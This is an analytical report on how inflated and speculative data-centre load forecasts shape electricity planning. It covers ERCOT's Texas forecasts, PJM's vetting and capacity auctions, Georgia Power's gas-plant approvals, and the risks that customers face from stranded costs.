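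London Economics' evidence shows that developers have reason to file duplicate requests and that people in the industry believe they do, but it does not give a value for r. To estimate r, researchers would have to match requests across utilities to identify duplicates, then compare regions where similar developers faced different forecasts. Utilities keep most of the necessary records confidential. The evidence from Texas and PJM makes the feedback plausible but does not show how much of the rise in forecasts is due to that feedback.

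### Texas

In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367,790 MW in 2032. The record at the time was 85,508 MW, set in August 2023, which Texas has since passed (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Without new large and medium-sized customers, the 2032 figure would be about 111,000 MW (FOX 7 Austin, *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*). Projects that were not yet operating accounted for the other 257,000 MW or so, 70% of the total.

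ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that its forecast was probably higher than future growth would be, Utility Dive reported. For summer 2026, then only a few months away, ERCOT expected a peak of 90,500 to 98,000 MW, below the roughly 112,000 MW in the forecast.

The gap arose largely from state law. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) explains that before 2024 ERCOT counted only large customers with signed contracts. A 2023 law, House Bill 5066, required regulators to consider customers who had not yet signed when judging whether the state needed a new transmission line. Under revised rules, ERCOT then began accepting a letter from an officer of the local transmission company attesting that the load was coming.

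Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the number of projects supported by such letters rose from 92 to 281, and forecast data-centre load for 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW. Some of that increase reflects better reporting, since 17 transmission companies answered the second survey, up from 7 for the first.

By 2025 enough large customers had opened for ERCOT to compare their plans with what happened. Large loads due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average. Data centres due in those years drew 49.8% of the power requested. Of the load that officers' letters had promised for 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. ERCOT used these results to adjust its forecast, but chose different discounts for different purposes:

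| | Adjusted forecast (April 2025) | Transmission plan (June 2025) | Forecast for ERCOT's own fee income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 180 days | none | 365 days |
| Data centre with a contract | 49.8% of request | 100% of request | 49.8% of energy |
| Other load with an officer's letter | 55.4% of request | 55.4% of request | 20% of energy |

A data centre supported only by a letter received both percentage reductions. In the transmission plan, 100 MW of such load became 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). The hypothetical 300 MW project would therefore count as 83 MW with a letter and as the full 300 MW with a contract. Under the April method, it would have counted as 149 MW with a contract. RMI calculated that the adjusted forecast for 2030 kept 37% of the load that customers had requested.

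ERCOT funds itself through a fee on each unit of energy, so a forecast that is too high leaves it short of income. Its fee forecast assumed a full year's delay and only a fifth of the energy promised in letters, which Vegas and colleagues describe as a conservative basis for funding. A transmission planner worries more about a forecast that is too low, since a line that is too small may leave customers without power. Both forecasts are defensible for their purposes, but neither is necessarily ERCOT's best estimate of demand.

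The back-test may err in either direction. Some of the load missing in February 2025 was probably late rather than cancelled, so a forecast that applies both the 55.4% reduction and the 180-day delay counts some of the delay twice. Some data centres had also just opened and may still have been adding servers. But developers planned most of these projects before the AI boom brought in so many newcomers, and the projects now in the queue may do worse.

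These adjustments applied to the 2025 forecast, not to the 367,790 MW forecast published a year later. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave regulators two options for adjusting the later forecast. The first was a new discount based on how many of the computing projects due by March 2026 had opened. The second, which ERCOT preferred, was to count the large loads in "Batch Zero", a single study of the mature projects in its queue.

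The study would replace a process in which ERCOT examined requests one at a time and each new request made earlier results out of date. It will tell each project how many megawatts it can draw in each year from 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). By late July, developers and utilities had submitted about 498 GW of large loads. Of these, 274 GW lacked a qualifying study and another 20 GW lacked the computer model that ERCOT needs to test how a site would behave on the grid. That left about 205 GW eligible, more than twice the 2023 record. Many of the eligible projects were poorly prepared, since ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 models acceptable on first review.

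ERCOT argued that Batch Zero was a firmer basis for the forecast because it would end in a transmission plan that companies could build. Projects in the batch will get lines and an allocation of power, while those outside it will have to wait for a later study. Load in the early 2030s may then resemble the forecast partly because ERCOT used the same list of projects to make the forecast and to decide which ones could connect.

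The preliminary forecast delayed planning instead of setting off construction. Regulators excused ERCOT from producing its May report on reserves and its 2026 regional transmission plan, according to its June bulletin (ERCOT, 2026). By late July, ERCOT officials expected demand to double by 2032 rather than quadruple, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026).

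On August 3 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT (2026) paused the approvals that let data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power, which delayed 17 projects that had finished every other step. It also postponed the adjusted forecast until it has checked which projects qualify. ERCOT is due to file its findings on December 10, 2026, and will disqualify projects that fail the check or do not respond.

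### How PJM vets large loads

PJM has no queue for large customers and relies on utilities to report them. In September 2026, twelve utilities presented their requests for additions to the next forecast. Under the current rules, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), projects in the near-term years need a firm commitment, such as a signed obligation to take service or to pay for construction. PJM treats later projects as less certain. RMI puts the dividing line at three years and adds that PJM will count only part of a later project unless it shows progress, such as control of a site or money committed.

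The strict test makes sense for the near term, because a data centre due to open within three years should already have a contract. But a utility can rarely finish a new gas plant in three years, so the later forecast years, for which PJM has to accept weaker evidence, matter most for ordering plants. The near-term years matter more for PJM's capacity auctions.

PJM has also begun to look for duplicate requests. Utilities must ask customers whether they have filed the same project elsewhere, and must give the responsible regulator a chance to comment. According to London Economics, public-interest groups had complained to federal regulators in 2025 that PJM could not tell whether a project had been filed in more than one utility's territory. The new question should catch some duplicates, but it depends on developers answering truthfully, and PJM still cannot see their requests in Texas or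 Georgia.

For the first time, PJM has hired consultants to make an independent forecast. Stover and Patria's draft starts with national demand for computing and assigns PJM 35% of it, the region's share of capacity built or under construction. The model then caps demand at the level that supplies of chips, metals and electricity allow. In the model, data centres above the cap open later, install their own generators or go to another region, and some of the demand disappears permanently. A separate list of individual projects determines where and when the remaining load arrives.

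This method keeps duplicate proposals out of the regional total, but a forecast lowered because power is expected to be scarce could be self-fulfilling if PJM then arranged for less power. To avoid a similar circularity in their near-term supply estimates, the consultants counted power plants already in PJM's connection queue instead of letting their model add plants whenever demand rose. Even with those plants, supply in the draft fell about 30 GW short of PJM's reserve requirement in the early 2030s if the 2026 load forecast came true. PJM will publish its next forecast in January 2027.

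### Are there enough chips?

A developer can file the same project with three utilities, but can install each chip only once. London Economics used this fact in 2025 to test the utilities' forecasts as a group. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the work. The calculation had four steps:

1. Forecasts covering about 77% of the US electricity system showed data-centre load rising by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
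2. Each AI chip, with its share of cooling, storage and networking, would add about 1,500 watts of load in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. The forecasts therefore implied that US data centres would install an average of 5.8 million AI chips a year.
4. World production, which was 3.85 million in 2023, would reach 7.9 million in 2030. Over the six years it would be enough for 63 GW.

For the forecasts to be right, US data centres would need 57 of those 63 GW, or 90% of the world's new AI chips, but the US had been buying a little under half. London Economics concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

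Some of its assumptions favoured the utilities. It left out nearly a quarter of the country and used the lowest forecast wherever a planner had published several. Its main weakness is the assumption that chip production would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, which it based on forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are only part of that industry's output, so manufacturers can increase their output of AI chips faster by making less of other products. Stover and Patria report that AI hardware is already using memory that would otherwise go into ordinary servers.

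The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed growth in chip production. If production grew by about 27% a year from 2024, the US could meet the forecasts with half of the world's chips. It also depends on how fast the power each chip draws rises, which London Economics put at about 3% a year and Stover and Patria put at 10%. At 10%, with the original number of chips, world production would support about 76 GW, and the share the US would need would fall from 90% to 75%.

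More recent forecasts suggest that the production estimate is out of date. BloombergNEF's July 2026 base case has US capacity growing by 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030. Its scenario based on expected chip sales is 42 GW higher in 2030, which brings US growth to about 113 GW, compared with London Economics' 63 GW for the world. BloombergNEF measures installed capacity, which exceeds the load that data centres draw, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Chip supply may still limit construction, though at a higher level than London Economics estimated. The research firm Omdia, which studied supply for Stover and Patria, found that AI memory was fully allocated and that the shortfall in one critical packaging material would reach 40% by 2028.

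The check therefore no longer gives much reason to reject the national forecasts of mid-2025. It still counts against the Texas forecast of April 2026, which included more than 250 GW of large loads in 2032. About 70% of the projects in ERCOT's queue are data centres. If they make up the same share of the forecast load, Texas alone would have about 175 GW of data centres in 2032, compared with BloombergNEF's chip-based upper bound of 207 GW added across the whole country by 2033.

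### Contracts and accountability

Utilities can reply that many of the projects they count have contracts. AEP Ohio has signed contracts for 17.8 GW, according to RMI. A signed contract is much better evidence than an enquiry because withdrawing costs money, though how much depends on the terms. London Economics found minimum bills ranging from 50% to 85% of contracted capacity and commitments as short as one year, though some utilities have proposed up to 30 years.

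Suppose the 300 MW project signs a contract with a 60% minimum. The customer must pay for at least 180 MW even if it uses less, so the utility can rely on that revenue. The customer may never use the other 120 MW, and it loses little by having requested it. ERCOT found that data centres drew half the power they requested, which is a reason to discount the size of a contracted project even when it is almost certain to open.

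Lawmakers and regulators have begun to obtain more information to check such claims. According to RMI, Pennsylvania's recent Load Forecast Accountability Act gives the state's utility commission access to contracts between utilities and their customers, and encourages it to work with PJM and other states to avoid counting the same project twice. Georgia Power files a public quarterly report on its list of possible projects, which includes more than 60 GW without binding commitments.

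In Texas, some routes into Batch Zero now require developers to disclose any substantially similar requests. State rules also let ERCOT ask regulators to adjust a forecast it considers unrealistic, as it did in May. But House Bill 5066 still requires regulators to consider load that no customer has signed for when they decide whether to approve a transmission line.

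## How utilities turn forecasts into power plants and lines

In Georgia, Louisiana and many other states, one company owns the power plants and lines in its territory, and no competitor may sell electricity there. In exchange for the monopoly, the company lets a state commission decide what it may build and charge. The company therefore has to convince the commission of its forecast before it can build at customers' expense.

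### From a forecast to a bill

The utility adds a reserve margin, which is spare capacity for breakdowns and extreme weather, to its forecast of peak load and subtracts the capacity it already has. In its integrated resource plan, it proposes ways to fill the gap. It then invites bids, chooses the winners (often its own projects) and asks the commission for permission to build or buy.

According to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*, state law requires the commission to certify a plant if it finds, among other things, that customers need it or will need it by the time it opens. Nobody can observe future need, so the load forecast is the main evidence for it.

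Once the plant is running, its cost joins the utility's rate base, the investment on which the utility may earn a return. The commission then sets prices that should bring in the revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

As an invented example, take a gas plant that costs $900 million and lasts 45 years, the life Georgia Power assumes for its new gas plants. It costs $20 million a year to operate, leaving out fuel and taxes. Shareholders and lenders each supply half the money, at allowed returns of 10% and 5%, so the overall return is 7.5%. In the first year:

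- Depreciation is $900 million ÷ 45 = $20 million.
- The return is 7.5% × $900 million = $67.5 million, of which shareholders receive $45 million.
- The revenue requirement is $20 million + $20 million + $67.5 million = $107.5 million.

In the second year the rate base is $880 million, and the return falls to $66 million. Over 45 years the returns add up to about $1.55 billion, so customers pay $2.45 billion for a $900 million plant, plus operating costs. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) estimated a similar ratio for Georgia Power's expansion in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, with customers paying $50 billion to $60 billion over the life of a $20 billion investment. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power’s Major Generation Expansion* gives a lower construction cost of $16.5 billion and the same range for what customers would pay.

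### Why a higher forecast can raise profit

Utilities generally pass on the cost of fuel without a profit, but they earn a return on what they build. If a higher forecast justifies two of the $900 million plants instead of one, shareholders receive $90 million in the first year instead of $45 million. They must also invest twice as much, so they gain only if the allowed return is higher than they could get elsewhere for the same risk.

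The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson analysed this incentive in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962). Let K be the utility's capital, s the return the commission allows and r the return investors require. If the commission holds the utility to exactly s, its profit beyond what investors require is

(s − r) × K.

With s at 7.5% and r at 6.5%, a $900 million plant brings in an extra $9 million in its first year. Averch and Johnson showed that such a firm uses more capital, and less of everything else, than it would need to produce the same output in the cheapest way. For example, a utility might build a plant when buying power would cost less. In their argument, the problem is how the firm chooses to produce its output. A high forecast gives the firm a second way to add capital, because it raises the amount of output that the commission thinks customers will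 need.

William Baumol and Alvin Klevorick (1970) and Paul Joskow (1974) objected that a commission fixes prices, not returns, and leaves them in place until the next rate case, so a utility that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. The incentive to invest also reverses when investors require a higher return than the commission allows, as they often did during the inflation of the 1970s. In statistical tests, Léon Courville (1974) found that American power plants used too much capital, but William Boyes (1976) did not. More recently, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found that utilities invested more when commissions allowed them higher returns on equity.

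This gives commissions a reason to check a utility's forecasts carefully, but it can't show that the utility inflated a particular forecast for profit, because a utility worried only about blackouts would also forecast high.

Georgia tries to weaken utilities' preference for building plants by letting them collect an "additional sum" on power they buy under long contracts. In December 2025 the commission set it at $2.65 a year per kilowatt, or about $7.5 million a year on the 2,821 MW of purchases it approved. The sum is not directly comparable with a return on equity, because the purchases need much less shareholder money than a plant does. Georgia Power will still own about 71% of the new capacity. Newsome and colleagues noted that no company outside Georgia Power's parent group, Southern Company, had offered to build a combined-cycle plant, the efficient type of gas plant that makes up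 the largest part of the expansion.

### Georgia Power's forecast

Georgia Power forecast no significant growth in data-centre load in the resource plan it filed in January 2022. It filed an update in October 2023 because developers were considering many more projects in the state. In response, the Georgia Public Service Commission approved gas turbines, batteries and power purchases, though its staff already had doubts about the new forecast. Robert Trokey, who directs the commission's electricity section, called it "likely skewed" towards too much load too early, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

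Georgia Power kept raising its forecast. By February 2025 it expected its winter peak to grow 58% in seven years, from 16,236 MW in 2024/25 to 25,590 MW in 2031/32. That July it asked to build or buy 9,885 MW of capacity, including five combined-cycle units.

The commission's Public Interest Advocacy Staff, who argue cases before the commissioners, spent the autumn examining the forecast. For each large project, Georgia Power estimates the probability that the developer will choose Georgia, that it will choose Georgia Power as its supplier, and that the project will open. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) disputed the estimates of whether developers would choose Georgia. The company gave a developer that held only an option on a site a 100% chance, the same as one that owned its land, and gave a developer with no site 50%. The staff would have given the developer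 with an option 50% and the one with no site 25%.

They also compared forecasts of large-customer load in 2025 with the actual load on July 31 of that year. The 2023 forecast was 454% too high, or more than five times the actual figure. The February 2025 forecast was 84% too high, and the August 2025 forecast was 16% too high. The sample is small, with only eight large projects operating, four of them data centres, and some may have added load later in the year. But 33 of the 135 data-centre projects that had ever been on the list of future projects had also dropped out.

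Georgia Power had been lowering its forecast for the next few years while raising it for later ones. Between the 2023 update and September 2025, the forecast winter peak for 2027 fell by 1,421 MW. Between the January and September 2025 editions, the forecast summer peak for 2031 rose by 426 MW. Delays could explain both changes, since a project that slips from 2027 to 2031 lowers the first figure and raises the second. The pattern still makes a commission's job harder, because utilities justify new plants with the forecasts for later years, which take the longest to check against actual demand.

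The staff produced two forecasts of their own. One counted only customers with signed contracts, and the other included some uncontracted projects, with lower probabilities. The costs in the last row come from a correction to the testimony that the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) published in November.

| Winter 2030/31 | Georgia Power | Staff, with some uncontracted load | Staff, contracts only |
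|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load (MW) | 25,065 | 22,323 | 20,559 |
| Capacity needed, with reserve (MW) | 31,365 | 27,602 | 25,421 |
| Capacity already planned (MW) | 22,500 | 22,635 | 22,635 |
| Shortfall (MW) | 8,865 | 4,967 | 2,786 |
| New capacity requested or recommended (MW) | 9,885 | 5,091 | 3,125 |
| Added revenue requirement in 2031 | $3.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.76 billion |

Georgia Power asked for about 1,000 MW more than its own forecast required. Trokey and colleagues calculated that nearly 70% of the request had no contract behind it. The staff preferred the contracts-only forecast, and recommended that the commission certify 3,125 MW at once, release up to 4,298 MW more as customers signed, and reject the remaining 2,463 MW. Newsome and colleagues estimated that the $3.4 billion would come to about $20 a month for a typical household if spread over all the electricity Georgia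 Power expected to supply in 2031, including what the new customers would use. If the company built everything and those customers never came, each household's share could be higher because the cost would be spread over fewer sales.

Georgia Power spokesperson Matthew Kent replied that the new capacity would also replace expiring contracts and provide backup, according to Now Habersham's *Georgia Power’s data center-driven energy expansion plan faces final hearings*. The staff had already accounted for both by including a reserve margin and a drop of about 2,000 MW in existing capacity between 2030 and 2031. Kent also argued that the staff's plan would "significantly inhibit" the company's ability to sign contracts with new large customers. If that is right, the forecast demand depended partly on approval of the plants.

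### What the commission decided

On December 10, 2025, the commission's staff and Georgia Power signed a settlement that gave the company everything it had asked to build or buy. The commissioners approved it 5–0 on December 19. Environmental groups had asked for a decision in January, and the law allowed until March 16, but the chairman refused to wait. The vote came just before two newly elected Democrats replaced the Republicans they had defeated (Tomich, 2025, *PSC approves huge electricity addition for utility Georgia Power*). Democrats have since won a majority on the commission (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*).

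In return, Georgia Power promised that revenue from large customers would take at least $8.50 a month off what a typical household would otherwise pay from 2029 through 2031. The next rate case has to assume a minimum amount of that revenue, so the company should bear the loss if those customers arrive late. The Georgia Public Service Commission went further in *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), saying that serving the new customers would not raise current customers' rates. But Georgia Power's promise covers only three years, while the gas plants are expected to last 45 years.

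The Georgia Public Service Commission kept jurisdiction over the case but did not make any plant conditional on a contract. T&D World's *Georgia PSC Approves Stipulated Agreement for New Power Generation Capacity* reports that the commission can still alter or reverse its approval if data centres do not sign, but its staff had warned that its powers would be weak after certification. The staff's lawyers read Georgia law as preventing the commission from later rejecting the cost of a certified plant as unreasonable unless the plant goes over budget. On their reading, it could penalise incompetent construction or fraud, but could not penalise the utility because nobody needed the plant.

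### The 68 GW pipeline and the contracts that followed

Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) lists large projects totaling 73 GW through the mid-2030s, as of the end of March 2026. RMI calculated from the report, filed in May, that these projects could draw more than 68 GW in 2032, about four times the highest load the utility has ever served. More than 80% of this load was still in technical review, with no binding commitment.

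The 68 GW is the total for a list of possible projects. Georgia Power has never forecast demand close to that, and the December approval did not rely on it. The list also changes quickly. Projects totalling 14.3 GW left it in the third quarter of 2025, Utility Dive reported, and 12.6 GW joined in the first quarter of 2026.

Commitments are a better guide. In March they came to 12.4 GW, with about 9.6 GW under signed contracts and the rest under formal requests for service. Customers had broken ground on projects totaling 8.5 GW. By April 23 commitments had reached 15.6 GW, according to Georgia Power (2026), with only one more customer than in March. That customer was almost certainly OpenAI, which plans a campus near Savannah. Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), filed in August, describes a signed contract for 3,210 MW, exactly the size of a project that was in technical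 review in March. Southern's executives said in July that customers had already claimed all the capacity requested the year before (Swartz, *Southern Company’s data center pipeline keeps filling up*, 2026).

These contracts show that the staff's contracts-only forecast was too low as a prediction, although the staff had meant it as a limit on risk. The contracts do not show that the higher forecast caused the demand. The two forecasts for 2031 differed by 4,506 MW, and the plant capacity that followed from them differed by 6,760 MW, or 1.5 MW of plant for each megawatt of forecast load. About 1.25 MW of that 1.5 MW is the normal allowance for load plus reserve.

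That ratio probably overstates the investment effect. The staff were willing to release another 4,298 MW as contracts arrived, and OpenAI's contract alone would have used up much of it. Georgia would then have approved most of the same plants some months later, and the forecast's lasting effect would be closer to the 2,463 MW that the staff wanted to reject. This assumes OpenAI would have signed anyway. If it chose Georgia because the utility already had permission to build, the forecast had a larger effect. The contract's terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the power supply determined OpenAI's choice.

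### Texas approves lines for customers without contracts

Forecasts also guide decisions about transmission lines. In April 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas chose 765 kilovolts, more than twice the highest voltage then in use on the ERCOT grid, for new lines into the Permian Basin, the oil region of west Texas. It relied on ERCOT's 2024 forecast that the region's peak load would reach roughly 26 GW by 2038. Much of that load was oil and gas equipment switching to grid power, and much of the rest was data centres and other large customers.

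House Bill 5066, the law that made Texas regulators consider customers without contracts, also required the plan for the Permian Basin. ERCOT prepared the plan's forecast before its 2025 back-test gave it reason to discount data centres' requests. The statewide forecast from that period was just as generous. It put peak demand in 2030 at 148 GW, 73% above the record, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025).

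If a later forecast is lower, a utility can scale back a group of power plants more easily than a transmission line. Georgia Power could drop one of its five gas units, but a line is useful only if it runs the whole way, and its owner has to choose the voltage at the start. The Permian lines would still serve oilfields if the data centres did not come. Texas spreads transmission costs over customers across the grid, so households far from the Permian Basin will help pay for the lines in either case.

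### Contracts that end before the plants do

A signed contract protects other customers only while it lasts. Meta's original contract with Entergy Louisiana runs for 15 years, and the three gas units that Entergy is building for Meta's site will cost about $3.2 billion. If Entergy recovers that cost evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will be outstanding when the contract ends. If it takes 45 years, about $2.1 billion will be. The risk to other customers is smaller if Meta's payments cover the plants faster, and it disappears if Meta renews or another customer takes the power.

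OpenAI's contract in Georgia is longer, at 25 years, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of Southern's earnings call. At the end of a 25-year contract, $400 million of the cost of the invented $900 million plant would still have to be recovered. If OpenAI then left and nobody replaced it, other customers would owe $20 million in depreciation and $30 million in returns the next year, plus the cost of operating or closing the plant. Georgia Power assumes that its batteries will last 20 years, so a 25-year contract would outlast them.

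The OpenAI contract also includes 1 GW of demand that can be reduced at peak times (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*), so the campus needs less generating capacity. Democratic commissioners still consider the deal risky for households (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center goes under*).

Older contracts offer less protection. Trokey and colleagues found that most of the contracted load in Georgia Power's plans came from agreements signed in 2023 and 2024, before the commission changed its rules. Those agreements have shorter terms and let customers leave without a penalty. Newer ones include minimum bills and exit payments, which large-load tariffs in other states also require.

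A stranded cost is the unrecovered cost of a plant that is no longer needed. A commission can leave it in the rate base, so that other customers pay both the depreciation and the return. It can allow the depreciation but no return, which splits the loss between customers and shareholders. Or it can exclude the plant, so that shareholders bear the whole loss. Pennsylvania excluded nuclear plants that utilities had cancelled, and the US Supreme Court upheld its law in *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* in 1989. Georgia's rules make exclusion unlikely for a certified plant.

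Some utilities have accepted more of the risk in advance. Newsome and colleagues cite two Kentucky utilities that agreed in a settlement not to recover the cost of a new gas plant from customers until they have signed service agreements. The utilities can still plan the plant based on a forecast.

### When finishing is cheaper than cancelling

Past spending can make it expensive to change course, even after everyone agrees the forecast was wrong. This is called lock-in, and it can happen even when everyone acts rationally.

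Suppose a utility starts building the $900 million plant and then learns that the data centres are not coming. Without them the finished plant would be worth only $400 million, so the utility would not have started had it known. But if it has already spent $600 million, finishing costs another $300 million and produces a plant worth $400 million, a gain of $100 million from that point. Cancelling the construction contracts would instead cost it $50 million. With these numbers, finishing is the better choice once the utility has spent more than $450 million, half the total.

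This calculation treats the utility and its customers as one, but their interests differ. Trokey and colleagues expected Georgia Power to seek recovery of what it had sensibly spent on a cancelled plant, including financing costs. It would lose the future return on the part it never built. If the allowed return is attractive, shareholders may therefore prefer to finish a plant even when cancelling it would be better for customers. Utilities do cancel plants when the economics are bad enough, as Washington State's utilities did with nuclear plants in the 1980s.

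A utility can become committed to a project before regulators approve it. Georgia Power had already paid for engineering studies and for places in the queue for scarce equipment. It told the commission that if any project was not approved, it would ask customers to cover whatever part of this spending it could not put to use elsewhere. The commission's staff objected that rival bidders had to absorb their own losses. The commission approved every project, which made the question moot.

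A utility with a surplus can also look for new customers. The commission's staff listed this among the ways Georgia Power could deal with contracts that fell through. It is a sensible way to limit the loss, but it means a forecast that was wrong about particular data centres could lead the utility to recruit others.

Expected demand also keeps old plants open. In 2025 the Georgia commission let Georgia Power postpone retirements at Plant Scherer and Plant Gaston, which preserved about 928 MW through 2034. Postponing a closure takes no new construction, and the utility can reverse it in a few years if the load does not appear, so it is the weakest form of lock-in. Customers still have to pay for ageing equipment, though, and its emissions continue to pollute the air nearby.

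### Would surplus plants find other uses?

Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who co-founded RMI, warned in 2025 that the US risked a "12-figure overbuild", meaning at least $100 billion of unneeded data centres and power supply. He recalled that in 1999 the coal industry had predicted that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Officials believed it, and investors lost money on power plants that nobody needed. Lovins proposed making developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance, so that whoever backed the guarantee would price the risk of default.

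Part of Lovins's case relied on how little data-centre demand had grown by 2024. That part is now much weaker, because by the end of 2025 the country had more data-centre capacity than BloombergNEF had forecast. The financial warning does not depend on it, because a utility can correctly predict strong growth in demand and still build for customers who go elsewhere.

The consultancy McKinsey thinks a surplus of power is unlikely. Its *Powering AI* argues that power plants can serve factories, homes and offices, or replace old plants that close, whereas the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid around 2000 could only carry data. McKinsey estimates that the US has 40 GW of spare capacity that operators can call on when needed, and another 100 GW committed. It expects 50 to 75 GW of capacity to retire and demand to grow by 120 GW by 2030, which would leave a shortage of 30 to 55 GW.

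The shortage would disappear if demand grew by 25% to 46% less than McKinsey expects and the other figures stayed the same. The forecast calls for some caution because even the projects McKinsey classes as contracted or highly likely add up to about twice the demand it projects for 2030. Some customers with contracts will presumably be late or use less than they signed for.

The retirements are uncertain as well. McKinsey counts on old plants closing to make room for new ones, but it also reports that utilities are keeping old plants open because they expect AI demand. If that demand falls short, utilities can close the old plants, and the new ones would then save fuel and repairs. Those savings would be much smaller than the data-centre revenue that was supposed to pay for the new plants.

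A surplus plant's usefulness depends heavily on where it is. States differ widely within McKinsey's national total, and a surplus in Georgia cannot relieve a shortage in Virginia without enough transmission between them. A substation or a short line built for one campus may have no other use. The staff's estimates of Georgia Power's costs left out most of the transmission for new large customers, so they understate this part of the risk.

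Newsome and colleagues also distinguished between types of plant. They put most of the new combined-cycle units on their conditional list because these units cost a lot to build and make sense only if somebody buys their energy for much of the year. They were more willing to approve contracts with existing gas plants, which involve no construction and expire after 10 to 20 years. They also accepted two large batteries, which can help at peak times regardless of who the customers are.

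Even a plant that is eventually needed can be expensive while it stands idle. If the $900 million plant went unused for its first five years, depreciation and returns over that period would come to about $420 million. Much of the surplus fibre from 2000 did eventually carry data, but by then many of the companies that laid it had gone bankrupt. A regulated utility is less likely to go bankrupt, because it can ask its other customers to pay these costs in the meantime.

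## How forecast data centres raise prices in the PJM capacity auction

Georgia Power can add an approved plant to its rate base and recover the cost from customers over decades. In much of the region served by the grid operator PJM, home to about 67 million people, power plant owners have no such guarantee. They build if they expect to earn enough from selling electricity and from capacity auctions, in which PJM pays owners to commit to having their plants available in a future year. A higher load forecast therefore leads to construction mainly by raising what investors expect to earn.

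### From a forecast to a price

PJM starts with its forecast of peak load for a delivery year, which runs from June to May, and works out how much capacity would keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a requirement of 156,013 MW, which is 0.9401 times the forecast peak, so the forecast was about 165,950 MW. The requirement can be lower than the peak because PJM counts each plant at less than its full output, based on how reliably it is likely to run when the grid is under most strain.

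PJM also draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each possible total of capacity. The price is high when capacity is scarce and falls as the surplus grows. Owners offer their plants at the lowest price they will take, and PJM accepts the cheapest first until the offer price meets the curve. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, even if its owner offered to take less. PJM charges utilities and other suppliers according to their customers' share of load in the five highest summer hours (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*), and the suppliers pass the cost on.

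An invented example shows how sensitive the price is to the forecast. Suppose PJM pays $300 per megawatt per day when capacity exactly meets its requirement, and $50 less for each percentage point of surplus. Plants totalling 104,000 MW offer their capacity at very low prices. If the requirement is 100,000 MW, the surplus is 4% and the price is $100. If a higher forecast raises the requirement to 102,000 MW, the surplus falls to about 2% and the price rises to about $200. Customers then pay $7.6 billion a year instead of $3.8 billion for the same plants.

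### The July 2026 result

In July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for 2028/29 at $325 per megawatt per day:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion.

Customers will not pay all of this at the auction price, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from that price (PJM, 2026). But two years before the first expensive auction, the price was $34.13, and for 2024/25 it was $28.92.

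The *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the increase is due to data centres. Monitoring Analytics reruns each auction without the data-centre load in the forecast and compares the total cost with the actual one. It later attributed $6.3 billion of the cost of the July 2026 auction, or 38% of the total, to data centres, according to BTW Media. Over four auctions, the sum is $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion.

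| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Due to data centres, according to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

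The cost attributable to data centres fell even though their load was growing. One reason is that the last three auctions all cleared at a price cap, which limited how much any load could add to the cost. The cost without data centres also rose, from about $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion. Even $5.4 billion is more than twice the $2.2 billion cost of the 2024/25 auction, so data centres do not explain the whole increase. Starting with the 2025/26 auction, PJM gave many plants a lower reliability rating, which reduced the capacity it could count. Dominion's territory in Virginia also joined that auction, so the totals before and after are not strictly comparable.

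### How much is due to data centres that don't exist yet?

In January 2026 the monitor separated the effect of existing data centres on prices from that of forecast ones. According to a summary in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that "speculative" data centres raised prices in the December 2025 auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%.

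The 61% appears to be an increase in the auction's total cost. Utility Dive reports that unbuilt data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion. Without them the auction would have cost $10.2 billion, and $6.2 billion is 61% of that. The other $0.3 billion of data-centre costs is about 3%, close to the association's 4%. Three auctions cost $47.2 billion in total, of which the monitor attributed $21.3 billion to unbuilt data centres, but the association says that unbuilt data centres could add more than $47 billion over three years.

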